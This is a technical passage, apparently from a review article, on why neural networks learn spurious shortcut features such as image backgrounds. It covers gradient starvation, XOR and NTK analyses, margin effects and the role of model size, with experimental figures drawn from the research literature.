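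This difference affects whether a repair lowers average accuracy. Removing the background's influence from the network with clear birds would raise its accuracy from 97.1% to 97.7% at 5% conflict, and by 56 points on conflicting pictures. In the network with blurry birds, the same change would lower accuracy at 5% conflict from 96.0% to 84.1%. Whoever deploys that network has to choose between average performance now and protection against a shift, unless they can find better evidence about the birds.

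Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that rational weighting can't explain many of the standard examples, including Waterbirds and CelebA, because the core feature in those examples determines the label, so the shortcut adds no information. This is consistent with the additive model, in which the core feature's log-odds grow without limit as it becomes more reliable, while the background's stay at 2.94.

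Puli and colleagues showed that ordinary training can overweight a shortcut even when another feature fully determines the label. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number gave the label exactly, another was a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time and was ten times larger, and the rest were noise. The classifier got every training example right, with a loss of around one billionth, so training had not stopped too early. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of those where it didn't. It had used the noise to fit the training examples where the shortcut was wrong, and this didn't help on new examples. Puli and colleagues attribute the overweighting to the way training enlarges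 margins.

Real networks lie between the two cases, because a network may not recognize every bird even when the label depends only on the bird. The model gives a rough way to place them. Kirichenko and colleagues' network trained at 95% scored 93.7% on grey backgrounds. A rational learner with that accuracy from the bird alone would score about 72% on conflicting pictures, close to the network's worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. These figures suggest that the network gave the background about as much weight as its imperfect knowledge of birds justified. The agreement may be partly luck, since the calculation ignores the unequal labels and the effect of an unfamiliar grey background. The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained on the same dataset had a worst-group accuracy of only 60%.

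### Why accuracy can fall below chance

A network that had only lost its ability to recognise birds would score about 50%, the same as guessing between two labels. A network that follows a shortcut can score much lower on conflicting examples, because the shortcut always points to the wrong label. In the additive model, accuracy on these examples is below 50% exactly when w is greater than m. The evidence from a typical bird is then too weak to outweigh the background, and the network correctly classifies only images with unusually clear birds.

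Puli and colleagues prove a corresponding result for their linear classifier. When the shortcut is strong and large enough, the margins on new conflicting examples follow a normal distribution centred below zero. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) prove a similar result for early training in a simplified neural network. They assume that the shortcut's strength, multiplied by 2α − 1, exceeds the core feature's strength, where α is the share of agreeing examples. If 95% of examples agree, the multiplier is 0.9. Under this assumption, the expected margin is negative on every conflicting example for a time, and the loss is above log 2, the loss of a classifier that always answers "50%".

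*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports several classifiers with a worst-group accuracy below 10% on new data, although many of them had classified the same groups perfectly in training. In one case, the classifier was almost always wrong on the worst group, while its average accuracy over the groups was about 50%. This means it was almost always right when the shortcut agreed with the core feature and almost always wrong when they conflicted.

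In the additive model, overall accuracy can't fall below that 50% when half the test examples conflict, as long as m is positive, because a larger w raises accuracy on the agreeing half while lowering it on the conflicting half. Overall accuracy can fall below 50% only if most of the examples conflict. With the blurry birds, it does so once about 73% of the pictures conflict.

### Why the network remains confident

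A network's output confidence depends on how far the logit is from zero. Two strong cues that point in opposite directions partly cancel, which lowers confidence, but a large w can still leave a large negative margin. The logit also doesn't show whether the cues disagreed, so a margin of −3 produces the same output whether the bird was invisible or clearly visible but outweighed.

The learner's confidence does not adjust when the data shift. If a bird is too blurred to provide any evidence, the ideal learner is 95% confident in the label that the background suggests, which is the correct confidence for the training data. When the background conflicts with the bird in half the pictures, the learner is still 95% confident in the blurred cases but right only half the time.

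On blurry birds at the training mix, the ideal learner is right 98.5% of the time when it is more than 90% confident. On conflicting pictures alone, it is right only 18% of the time at that confidence, compared with 31.8% across all conflicting pictures. With clear birds, a learner using three times the justified weight is more than 90% confident on 59% of conflicting pictures, and most of those answers are wrong.

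Jones and colleagues found the same reversal in trained networks that abstain when their confidence is below a threshold, a common safeguard in settings such as medicine. On CelebA, increasing the abstention rate raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy in the worst group, where more confident answers were more likely to be wrong. They prove that, for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, including the normal, abstention raises accuracy in groups that start above 50% and lowers it in groups that start below. Results on Waterbirds were mixed. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, abstaining on half the examples raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

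Confidence can also grow without any change in the answers. Multiplying every logit by the same number greater than 1 leaves m/s and w/s unchanged, so accuracy stays the same, but all the probabilities move towards 0 or 1. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can help during training. If a network follows the shortcut, scaling up its logits makes the training examples that conflict with the shortcut account for almost all of the loss, which pushes the network to stop relying on it. This correction doesn't happen after deployment, so the confident errors remain.

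### Where the simple sum may fail

Additivity is more likely to hold in Waterbirds because a pasted bird has a sharp outline and does not blend into the scene. In an ordinary photograph, a brown duck may be hard to see against reeds and easy to see on open water. The background then changes c as well as adding or subtracting w, so the loss of accuracy on conflicting pictures is only partly due to the shortcut's weight.

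Backgrounds can also add random variation, which may be why the network trained only on grey pictures did much worse on normal ones. Giving the background's contribution its own variance t² changes the predicted accuracy on conflicting examples to Φ((m − w)/√(s² + t²)). A larger t moves accuracy towards 50% in every group, while a larger w raises it in the agreeing groups and lowers it in the conflicting ones. Either could reduce worst-group accuracy, but if accuracy in the agreeing groups rises at the same time, that suggests a larger w.

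Independence given the label is a separate assumption, and it can fail even if a network's logits add up perfectly. If two cues share information, as webbed feet and a nearby shoreline might in photographs of a few species, a learner that adds their log-odds counts the shared evidence twice. In a second dataset from *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, the core feature directly influenced the shortcut, so the two were dependent even among examples with the same label. Accuracy under ordinary training still collapsed to 11.6%, so the collapse evidently doesn't require independence, although the exact formula for the ideal learner does.

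The additive model also treats m and w as given, but training on a shortcut may change both. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* separates four ways this could happen. The feature extractor may represent the shortcut more strongly or lose information about the core feature, and the classifier on top of it may amplify the shortcut or underuse the core feature. In the additive model, the two effects on the shortcut increase w, and the two effects on the core feature reduce m relative to s. All four lower (m − w)/s, so we can't tell them apart from accuracy on conflicting examples alone.

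## Why does training strengthen the shortcut first?

The additive model treats the contributions of bird and background as given, but a network learns them during training, usually at different speeds. Each step of training by gradient descent computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses only a small batch of examples.

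The examples in a batch do not count equally. For the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), the pull of one example on a weight is

pull = (probability given to the wrong label) × (increase in the margin per unit increase in the weight)

The first factor equals 1/(1 + e^margin). It is 98% at a margin of −4, 50% at 0, about 12% at 2 and about 1.8% at 4. An example that the network already classifies correctly and confidently therefore has almost no effect on the next step, whichever feature produced the correct answer.

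Suppose the background agrees with the label in 95% of the training pictures and the network picks up the background before the bird. At first, every margin is 0, so the network gives the wrong label a probability of 0.5 on every picture. The agreeing pictures pull the background's weight up by 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, and the conflicting ones pull it down by 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the weight grows. It stops growing when the background contributes 2.94 to the logit, which is the log-odds of a 95% probability. The network then gives the wrong label a probability of 5% on agreeing pictures and 95% on conflicting ones, and the two pulls cancel at 0.0475 each.

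For the bird, the two pulls add up, because the bird indicates the correct label in both kinds of picture. Their sum was 0.5 before the network learned the background and is now 0.095, so the network learns about birds at 19% of the original rate. Qiu and colleagues prove this more generally. If part of a network already weights the shortcut as strongly as the data justify and the rest still outputs almost nothing, the gradient for the core feature is 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without the shortcut, where λ is the share of conflicting examples. That leaves 4% of the gradient when 1% of the examples conflict, and 0.4% when 0.1% do. The conflicting examples supply half of the remaining gradient, however few there are.

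### Gradient starvation

The name for this effect, gradient starvation, comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described how the most frequent features in a class "starve" the less frequent ones of gradient. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first would reduce the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a very wide network, whose output is approximately a linear function of its weights, when two features differ in strength and their learning is coupled.

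Pezeshki and colleagues' simplest demonstration uses two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that depended on both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line just fitted between the groups. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, even though this left the boundary very close to some of the points. Training for longer, adding standard regularisers and changing the optimiser did not bring the curved boundary back, because the horizontal coordinate alone had already made the loss negligible.

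If large margins cut off the gradient, a penalty on large logits should help the network learn more features. Pezeshki and colleagues tested such a penalty on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. On coloured digits, with a test set that reversed the usual link between colour and label, accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. The penalised network had still learned the colour, since it scored 9.4% on coloured pictures with no digit, the same as the network without the penalty. But it was less confident about those pictures, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present.

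The digit result is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks, because even an ideal learner would follow the colour. A quarter of the dataset's labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time, while the colour predicts it 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the training set. CelebA is a better test because hair colour determines the label, but the version of the penalty used there has four settings to tune.

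### A network that has to build its core feature

The gradient starvation theorem treats features as fixed directions that the network can use from the start, but real networks have to build many of their features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) follows that process from the first step of training.

In their data, each example is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two numbers: +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples. The other numbers are noise.

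The network has one hidden layer of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative (ReLU), and multiplies the result by an output weight. The network's logit is the average of these products over all neurons. All weights start small and random, and both layers train together. Every step uses new examples, so the network can't memorise any.

The shortcut is much easier to find than the XOR, even though four neurons can compute the XOR exactly, because the shortcut predicts the label on its own and neither of the two core inputs that form the XOR does. No weighted sum of the core inputs can show whether they differ. A neuron can detect this only through the bend in ReLU's output at zero, so it learns about the XOR from examples in which the other inputs nearly cancel and the core inputs decide whether the neuron is active. Such examples are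 rare when the core weights are small and there are many noise inputs. Up to logarithmic factors, training initially pushes the core feature less strongly than the shortcut by a factor of √d, which is 10 for 100 inputs and 100 for 10,000.

LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases.

In Phase Ia, each neuron's weight on the shortcut input takes the same sign as its output weight. A neuron supports the shortcut if these signs match. With random starting weights, they differ in about half the neurons. The gradient pushes each neuron's shortcut weight towards the sign of its output weight, so the mismatched weights pass through zero and change sign. This takes very few steps because the weights start close to zero.

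In Phase Ib, once the signs match, each of the two weights speeds up the other's growth because the gradient on one is proportional to the size of the other. The shortcut weight then grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to ½ − λ. Up to a factor of two, this is the same discount for conflicting examples that Fazla and Hashemi found in their simplified network. The core weights can also grow exponentially, and nothing suppresses them yet, but they start far behind the shortcut weight. By the end of this phase, the network's answer matches the shortcut on almost every input.

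**Phase II: the core feature is held back.** This phase takes up most of the training. Because the output depends almost entirely on the shortcut, agreeing examples with the same label all have nearly the same positive margin, and the conflicting examples have negative margins of about the same size. LaBonte and Muthukumar call these margins "equal and opposite". If the average size is γ, the shortcut weight grows at a rate proportional to

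(1 − λ) × 1/(1 + e^γ) − λ × 1/(1 + e^(−γ))

The first term is the contribution of the agreeing examples and the second is that of the conflicting ones, as in the calculation for birds. Growth slows as the margins increase. It slows much more for the core weights, because the agreeing examples have little gradient left and the shortcut weight is now so large that the two core inputs almost never determine whether a neuron is active. The bound on core growth therefore shrinks exponentially as the shortcut's margin rises.

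The main theorem is that if λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs d grows, then with high probability accuracy tends to 1 on agreeing examples and to 0 on conflicting ones. This holds after about as much training as the network would need to learn the XOR if there were no shortcut.

The theorem describes the network at the end of that training period, so it doesn't rule out the network learning the XOR later. It also gives no cut-off for λ on a particular dataset, because its condition is about how λ changes as d grows. Checking whether λ is below 1/log d, which is 0.22 for 100 inputs and still 0.07 for a million, therefore doesn't settle whether the condition holds. The proof covers only binary inputs, one hidden layer and one shortcut.

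### When the core feature can catch up

If λ stays constant as d grows, the argument for Phase II no longer holds. The shortcut weight eventually passes the point where the two pulls balance and starts to shrink, which weakens the suppression of the core feature.

LaBonte and Muthukumar tested this in simulations with 100 inputs and ten neurons. When λ was large enough, several neurons learned the XOR around step 500. The neurons split into two groups, one with large core weights and small shortcut weights and the other with the reverse. A larger λ produced more core neurons. In further runs with 50 neurons, the network eventually classified both agreeing and conflicting examples perfectly at the larger values of λ, even though the shortcut neurons remained.

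To estimate how long the core feature takes to catch up, LaBonte and Muthukumar reduce the network to one idealised neuron. Its output weight always equals its shortcut weight, so the shortcut's contribution to the margin is the square of that weight. Without a core feature, this contribution settles at

γ* = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

This is the shortcut's log-odds again, and the corresponding weight is √γ*. The core weight starts at a small value w₀ and grows exponentially at the rate

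R = 2λ(1 − λ)γ*

Here 2λ(1 − λ) is the sum of the two pulls on the core feature, which was 0.095 for the birds, and γ* is the square of the neuron's output weight. The core weight reaches the shortcut weight at

τ* = ln(√γ*/w₀)/R

Time τ is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. At the crossing, the margin on conflicting examples is zero, and after it the neuron classifies them correctly. With w₀ = 0.01, the formulas give:

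| Conflicting share λ | Shortcut's margin γ* | Core growth rate R | Crossing time τ* | Steps at a learning rate of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.396 | 13 | about 250 |
| 5% | 2.94 | 0.280 | 18 | about 370 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 0.091 | 59 | about 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.014 | 404 | about 8,100 |

Reducing the conflicting share from 5% to 0.1% makes the wait 22 times as long. The starting weight, w₀, matters less because it affects the wait only through its logarithm. Dividing w₀ by ten adds about 8 units of time when the conflicting share is 5% and 167 when it is 0.1%.

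Time zero in these formulas is when the shortcut reaches its equilibrium. If the shortcut weight also starts at 0.01, reaching equilibrium takes roughly another 11 units, and this hardly changes for λ between 5% and 0.1%. When λ is 0.1%, the neuron therefore learns the shortcut in about 11 units and then relies on it for about 400 more. During most of that time, its training accuracy is 99.9% and its average loss is about 0.008. Someone watching those two numbers would have little reason to keep training, even though the neuron would still get every conflicting example wrong.

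These times are only rough guides to a real network. The crossing formula leaves out the growing core weight's effect on the margins, but this effect matters only shortly before the crossing. A more serious problem is that the idealised neuron represents both features, whereas separate neurons represented them in the simulations. The formula also gives a growth rate of zero when λ is 50%, because it makes the neuron's output weight depend on a shortcut that no longer predicts anything. A real network would still learn the XOR easily. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave a proof for the full network open and expect it to need new techniques.

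### Why more training may not help

In these analyses, the conflicting examples keep changing the weights because the network cannot memorise them. But most training sets are fixed, and the network sees the same examples many times, so it can memorise the conflicting ones. Once it has memorised a conflicting example, that example has a positive margin and stops changing the weights.

Puli and colleagues explain why their linear classifier can memorise so easily. They consider a classifier whose noise weights are the sum of the noise in each conflicting example, multiplied by the sign of that example's label. These weights raise the margin on the conflicting examples in proportion to the number of noise inputs. On the agreeing examples, the noise mostly cancels, and the disturbance grows only with the square root of that number. With enough noise inputs, the classifier can therefore fit the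 conflicting examples without changing its answers on the rest or reducing the shortcut's weight. Puli and colleagues propose loss functions that rise again once a margin passes a threshold, so that training favours similar margins on all examples.

How training samples its data may also matter. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on coloured digits and found that colour dominated at first and the digit later. Adding random noise to the images increased reliance on colour, while smaller batches reduced it. They also argue from theory that training on the full dataset at every step favours the shortcut and that small batches favour the core feature. However, they assume that the network already contains a separate part for each feature, so their theory can't explain how those parts arise.

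Their theory uses squared error instead of the logistic loss, but the slowdown still occurs. If the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, the pull on the core feature falls to 4λ(1 − λ) of its original strength once the model has fit the shortcut as well as squared error allows.

### Learning both features at once

Qiu and colleagues studied the same competition with a wider range of features, mostly in networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. Many of these features were parities, which are products of several inputs, each either +1 or −1. XOR is essentially the parity of two inputs, and parities get harder to learn as inputs are added. In a typical experiment, the shortcut was a parity of four inputs and the core feature a parity of ten. LaBonte and Muthukumar's results support all four of Qiu and colleagues' main findings, some by proof and others only by simulation.

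Models learn the core feature more slowly when the shortcut is simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning substantially. Correlation strength made little difference up to a certain point, beyond which the time needed to learn the core feature rose steeply.

Qiu and colleagues also found that separate groups of neurons learn the two features, partly because a neuron can get stuck on the shortcut. They prove that if each of a neuron's weights on the shortcut inputs is larger than all its core weights combined, the gradient on its core inputs is zero. Other neurons then have to learn the core feature. In image networks, where it is harder to tell what a neuron responds to, they refitted the last layer once for the core feature and once for the shortcut. Few neurons had large weights both times.

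The third finding is that a strong shortcut remains after the network has learned the core feature. The network's representation of the shortcut faded at correlation strengths around 60% but persisted at high strengths, even with regularisation. One reason is that some positive contribution from the shortcut still lowers the average loss as long as the core feature's contribution to the margin is finite. For example, at a correlation strength of 95%, when the core feature contributes 4, the average loss is lowest when the shortcut contributes about 1.5, half its log-odds.

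*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes a similar persistence in linear classifiers. Its tasks are deliberately easy, with a core feature that fully determines the label and classes that a straight boundary can separate. In the simplest case, each example consists of two numbers, a core feature equal to the label and a shortcut. The classifier that maximises the smallest margin ignores the shortcut, and gradient descent approaches that classifier in the limit. But the shortcut gains weight early, the gradients then decay, and removing its influence takes exponentially long. With both numbers on the same scale and a correlation strength of 95%, the shortcut's contribution settles near 1.47, while the core feature's grows only with the logarithm of training time. Raising the core contribution from 5 to 10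 takes about 150 times as long as reaching 5.

The fourth finding is that a network sometimes learns the shortcut and core features together instead of learning the shortcut first. Qiu and colleagues showed this with "staircase" features, which are built from products of one input, two inputs, three inputs and so on. A network learns a staircase one step at a time, starting with the simplest product. When the shortcut and core features were both staircases, the network learned parts of both at the same time, and its progress on each depended on their complexity and the correlation strength.

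The order in which a network learns features matters for methods that try to correct unlabelled shortcuts. *Just Train Twice*, for example, trains a first network briefly and treats the examples it gets wrong as likely cases where the shortcut conflicts with the label. It then trains a second network with more weight on those examples. This works only if the first network has learned the shortcut and little else when its training stops.

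Qiu and colleagues tested this method and a related one, SPARE. They scored each method by dividing the number of examples in both the predicted and true sets of conflicting examples by the number in either set. With parities, both methods found the conflicting examples. With staircases and a harder version of the stacked Dominoes images, the score never reached 0.5, and giving the selected examples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy. Qiu and colleagues argue that this weakness doesn't show up on popular benchmarks because their shortcuts are much simpler than their core features.

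LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis also implies that the first network must train at least until the end of Phase I. If it stops earlier, it has not yet learned the shortcut, and its errors may have little to do with which examples have a conflict between the shortcut and the core feature. But with staircase-like features, the network may already have learned part of the core feature by the time it has learned the shortcut.

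## Which correlates win?

A training set usually contains many properties that correlate with the label, and a network may rely heavily on one and hardly at all on another. This depends only partly on how reliably each property indicates the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how often it points to the correct label in training, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A shortcut's predictivity is its correlation strength. The background in Waterbirds has a predictivity of 95%, and it is probably also highly available because it fills most of the picture.

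### An experiment with two features

Hermann and colleagues varied predictivity and availability separately in artificial data. Each example began as two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of the core number matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut number matched it at most 90% of the time. Neither feature fully determined the label, so "core" here means only the more predictive feature.

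Hermann and colleagues multiplied each of these two numbers by an amplification factor, spread it over 100 inputs in a random pattern, and gave the network the sum of the two patterns. A larger factor makes a feature vary more across the inputs without making it more informative about the label. In other experiments, they made a feature less available by first passing it through random nonlinear layers.

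Both features help predict the label in this design, so a model should make some use of the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each trained model with an optimal classifier. They tested the model on 900 points spaced evenly over the two original numbers and scored how much more closely its answers followed the shortcut's sign than the core feature's. They then subtracted the optimal classifier's score to get the shortcut bias, which is zero when the model relies on the shortcut as much as the optimal classifier does.

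When the shortcut and the core feature were both 90% predictive, the networks relied more on whichever was more amplified. If the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. When the shortcut was 85% predictive and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, the bias toward it grew as Hermann and colleagues added layers. Linear models had almost no bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce one.

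Linear models can still overweight a large shortcut, as Puli and colleagues found, but their data included hundreds of noise inputs that the classifier used to memorise the conflicting examples. A linear model in the two-feature experiment cannot memorise examples this way because its inputs contain only two independent numbers.

Hermann and colleagues also found the effect in pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours carried the two features and whose sizes varied. A ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, relied too much on the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. On pictures from Waterbirds, making the background more predictive lowered accuracy far more than it would for an optimal classifier when the bird and background conflicted. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or removing the background's colour all raised accuracy on those conflicting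 pictures. The optimal classifier could use a bird feature that was 99% predictive. A network that recognises birds less reliably has good reason to use the background more, so part of the gap may reflect weak bird recognition.

### Why nonlinear networks favour available features

Hermann and colleagues explain the bias with the neural tangent kernel, a tool for analysing very wide networks. In such a network, each weight barely moves during training, and training depends on a fixed function of pairs of inputs, called the kernel. For two pictures, the kernel measures how much a training step on one changes the output for the other.

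Any kernel decomposes into eigenfunctions, which are patterns of outputs across all possible inputs, such as "high for water, low for land". Training fits each pattern independently, at a speed set by the pattern's eigenvalue λ. With squared error as the loss, the part of the error that matches the pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. Training therefore fits a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue in a tenth of the time.

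To measure how much a network depends on a feature, Hermann and colleagues calculated how its output pattern changes when the feature's amplification changes slightly. In a linear network, the two features always have equal sensitivity. In a ReLU network, a second, curved eigenfunction breaks the tie, and the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

a × μ

Here a is the feature's amplification, and μ is its average distance from zero in standard deviations. μ rises with predictivity: it is 1.28 at 90% and 1.04 at 85%. A shortcut that is right 85% of the time therefore needs only 1.24 times the amplification of a core feature that is right 90% of the time to outweigh it.

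This result gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The two sensitivities agree in their first eight derivatives and differ only in the ninth, which suggests that small changes in amplification have a very small effect. The proof also assumes that examples with the same label lie close together, and it replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler approximation.

### Shortcuts as the fastest patterns

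In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) drop the assumption that examples with the same label lie close together. They analyse a linear network trained on clustered examples, where the agreeing examples form the largest clusters. Patterns that belong to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first.

These patterns can also keep more influence after training has finished. If the clusters lie in directions at right angles to each other, squared error gives each cluster's direction a weight of

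πr / (σ² + πr²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, r is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the average variance within clusters. Suppose one cluster holds 95% of the examples, another holds 5%, and r is 1 for both. With a variance of 0.5, their weights are 0.66 and 0.09. With a variance of 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.83. When the examples in a cluster are almost identical, the network can fit both clusters nearly perfectly. When they vary, it has to compromise, and the compromise favours the larger cluster.

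For real networks, Lim and colleagues measure the availability of a set of image labels by how closely it aligns with the top eigenfunctions of the network's kernel. When the shortcut was a patch in the corner of a handwritten-digit image, its availability rose as the patch grew from one pixel to seven by seven pixels. In pretrained networks on Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut labels were more available than the correct ones.

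The evidence from Waterbirds and CelebA is weaker than it sounds. Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels by looking at the networks' test predictions, so the labels were almost guaranteed to match those predictions closely. On Waterbirds with the usual loss, the difference in availability averaged 0.015 over five runs, less than the spread of 0.045. Their measure also rises with correlation strength, so it separates availability from predictivity less cleanly than amplification does.

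Lim and colleagues also report a case that their measure missed. They shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a ResNet-18 from random weights. The network first learned to answer "landbird" for every picture, which is right for about 78% of the training set. The correct labels are closer to this constant answer than the background labels are, so they were more available throughout training. The network's answers matched the correct labels better early on, but matched the background better by the end. A shortcut can therefore win even if it looks less available than the core feature and the network learns it later. They suspect that the background won because its predictivity was 95%, against 78% for the constant answer.

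### Training as a game between examples

In the kernel accounts, the kernel stays fixed and the number of examples in each training step has no obvious role. That number is central to the account by Li and colleagues, which uses evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread through a population when successful ones gain followers.

In this game, the players are the training examples. Each follows either a core strategy, which mainly trains the part of the network that detects the core feature, or a shortcut strategy, which mainly trains the part that detects the shortcut. An example's payoff is the drop in its loss, and the strategy with the higher payoff gains examples at the next step.

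Suppose early training has already strengthened the shortcut part. With one plausible choice of values, the payoff formula gives each example 1.02 if all of them follow the core strategy and 0.57 if all of them follow the shortcut strategy. When the examples are evenly split, the shortcut strategy earns slightly more than the core strategy (0.37 versus 0.36), which makes it safer in a mixed population. Li and colleagues add rare random switches between strategies and prove that, under certain conditions, training on the full dataset at every step ends with every example following the shortcut strategy.

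Small batches change this outcome because a few core-strategy examples can land in the same batch by chance. The core strategy then has a high payoff in that batch and can spread, even though it is rare in the dataset as a whole. Li and colleagues identify two practical obstacles. Memorising noise lowers the loss, which shrinks the core strategy's advantage, and a network that has relied on the shortcut for long enough may be hard to switch to the core strategy.

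Their theory also implies that networks first learn whatever explains most of the variation in the raw inputs. In their coloured digits, colour explained 25.4% of the variation between images, and digit class explained 16.6%. When every training step used the full dataset, the gradients from different images were still grouped by colour at the end of training. With batches of 128, they were grouped by digit class instead. Test accuracy was 97.10% for full-dataset training and 98.06% for small batches. But the test images had the same link between colour and label as the training images, so these scores are weak evidence of how either network would perform if that link changed.

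### Why a perfectly predictive core feature can lose

In 2020, Nagarajan and colleagues asked why ordinary training relies on a shortcut even when the core feature fully determines the label, as it does in Waterbirds. They used the deliberately easy tasks described earlier, with a shortcut that takes only two values.

Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9. They converted each image into enough random features to make perfect separation possible, and added one number to represent a background colour. As they raised the correlation between colour and label in steps from 50% to 100%, accuracy fell steadily on test data where the colour always indicated the wrong label.

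This experiment used the maximum-margin classifier, which gradient descent converges to. It places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. Equivalently, it has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

Suppose a model has only two inputs. The core feature is +1 or −1 and always matches the label, while the shortcut is +2 or −2 and sometimes conflicts with the label. The smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1 are 1 on the core feature and 0 on the shortcut, because a positive weight on the shortcut would lower the margin of the conflicting examples.

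Now suppose there are 20 training examples, one of them conflicting, and each also has a private input that equals 3 for that example and 0 for all the others. The private inputs stand for details such as pixel noise or an odd feather. Consider a classifier with a weight of 0.4 on the core feature, 0.3 on the shortcut, and 0.4 on the conflicting example's private input, in the direction of its label:

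margin on agreeing examples = 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1

margin on the conflicting example = 0.4 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 1

The length of these weights is √(0.4² + 0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.64, compared with 1 for the classifier that uses only the core feature. The nearest training example is therefore 1.56 units from the boundary instead of 1. But a new conflicting example has a different private input, one absent from the training data. Its margin is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the classifier mislabels it.

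The exact maximum-margin classifier also puts small weights on the other private inputs. The table gives its results for this example and several variations, all with 20 training examples.

| Conflicting examples | Size of shortcut | Size of private inputs | Core contribution | Shortcut contribution | Margin on a new conflicting example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | −0.13 |
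| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.49 | 0.37 | +0.12 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.17 | +0.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.31 | +0.18 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.18 | +0.62 |

More conflicting examples make memorising harder overall, and smaller private inputs make each example harder to memorise. A smaller shortcut needs a larger weight to make the same contribution. Any one of these changes is enough here for the model to rely on the core feature over the shortcut.

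Nagarajan and colleagues call the underlying imbalance geometric skew. Without the shortcut, the classifier needs weights of length 0.32 to give the single conflicting example a margin of 1, and weights of length 0.83 to give all 20 examples that margin. It can therefore keep its weights small by using the shortcut for the many examples that agree with it and memorising the one that conflicts.

The second cause that Nagarajan and colleagues identify, statistical skew, comes from the unequal numbers of agreeing and conflicting examples. Because of it, gradient descent takes a long time to remove the influence the shortcut gains early in training. The researchers also show that linear classifiers do not rely on the shortcut in these easy tasks if both skews are absent.

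### Is the preference for large margins to blame?

Puli and colleagues, whose linear classifier resembled the first row of the table, attributed shortcut reliance to the preference for large margins. Lim and colleagues argue that this preference is not the only cause. They studied the penalty on large logits that Pezeshki and colleagues used against gradient starvation. In a linear network, as the penalty gets stronger, the relative weights of the features approach those from squared error. Squared error still favours the largest clusters, even though it does not reward ever larger margins. Their networks showed signs of shortcut reliance with the ordinary loss, with the penalty and with squared error. On coloured digits, accuracy was about 92% in all three cases, compared with more than 98% for a network trained on digits without the colours.

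Controlling margins can evidently still help a great deal, though it is not guaranteed to remove the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues got their large improvement on CelebA from a version of the penalty with several settings to tune, whereas Lim and colleagues trained their image networks with a single fixed strength.

### Larger models and memorisation

A larger model has more ways to memorise individual examples, much like larger private inputs in the table. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, tested whether this makes shortcuts worse. Unlike ordinary training, theirs gave every group the same total weight in the loss, so that the few conflicting examples counted as much as the many agreeing ones.

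Among small ResNets of different widths trained on CelebA, the narrowest still made errors on the training set and had a worst-group test accuracy of 74.4%. The widest fitted every training image and had better average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy was below 40%. Among linear classifiers trained on Waterbirds using random combinations of features from a pretrained network, the best worst-group accuracy, 73.4%, came from a classifier with only 90 combinations. Classifiers large enough to fit the whole training set reached at most 57.6%.

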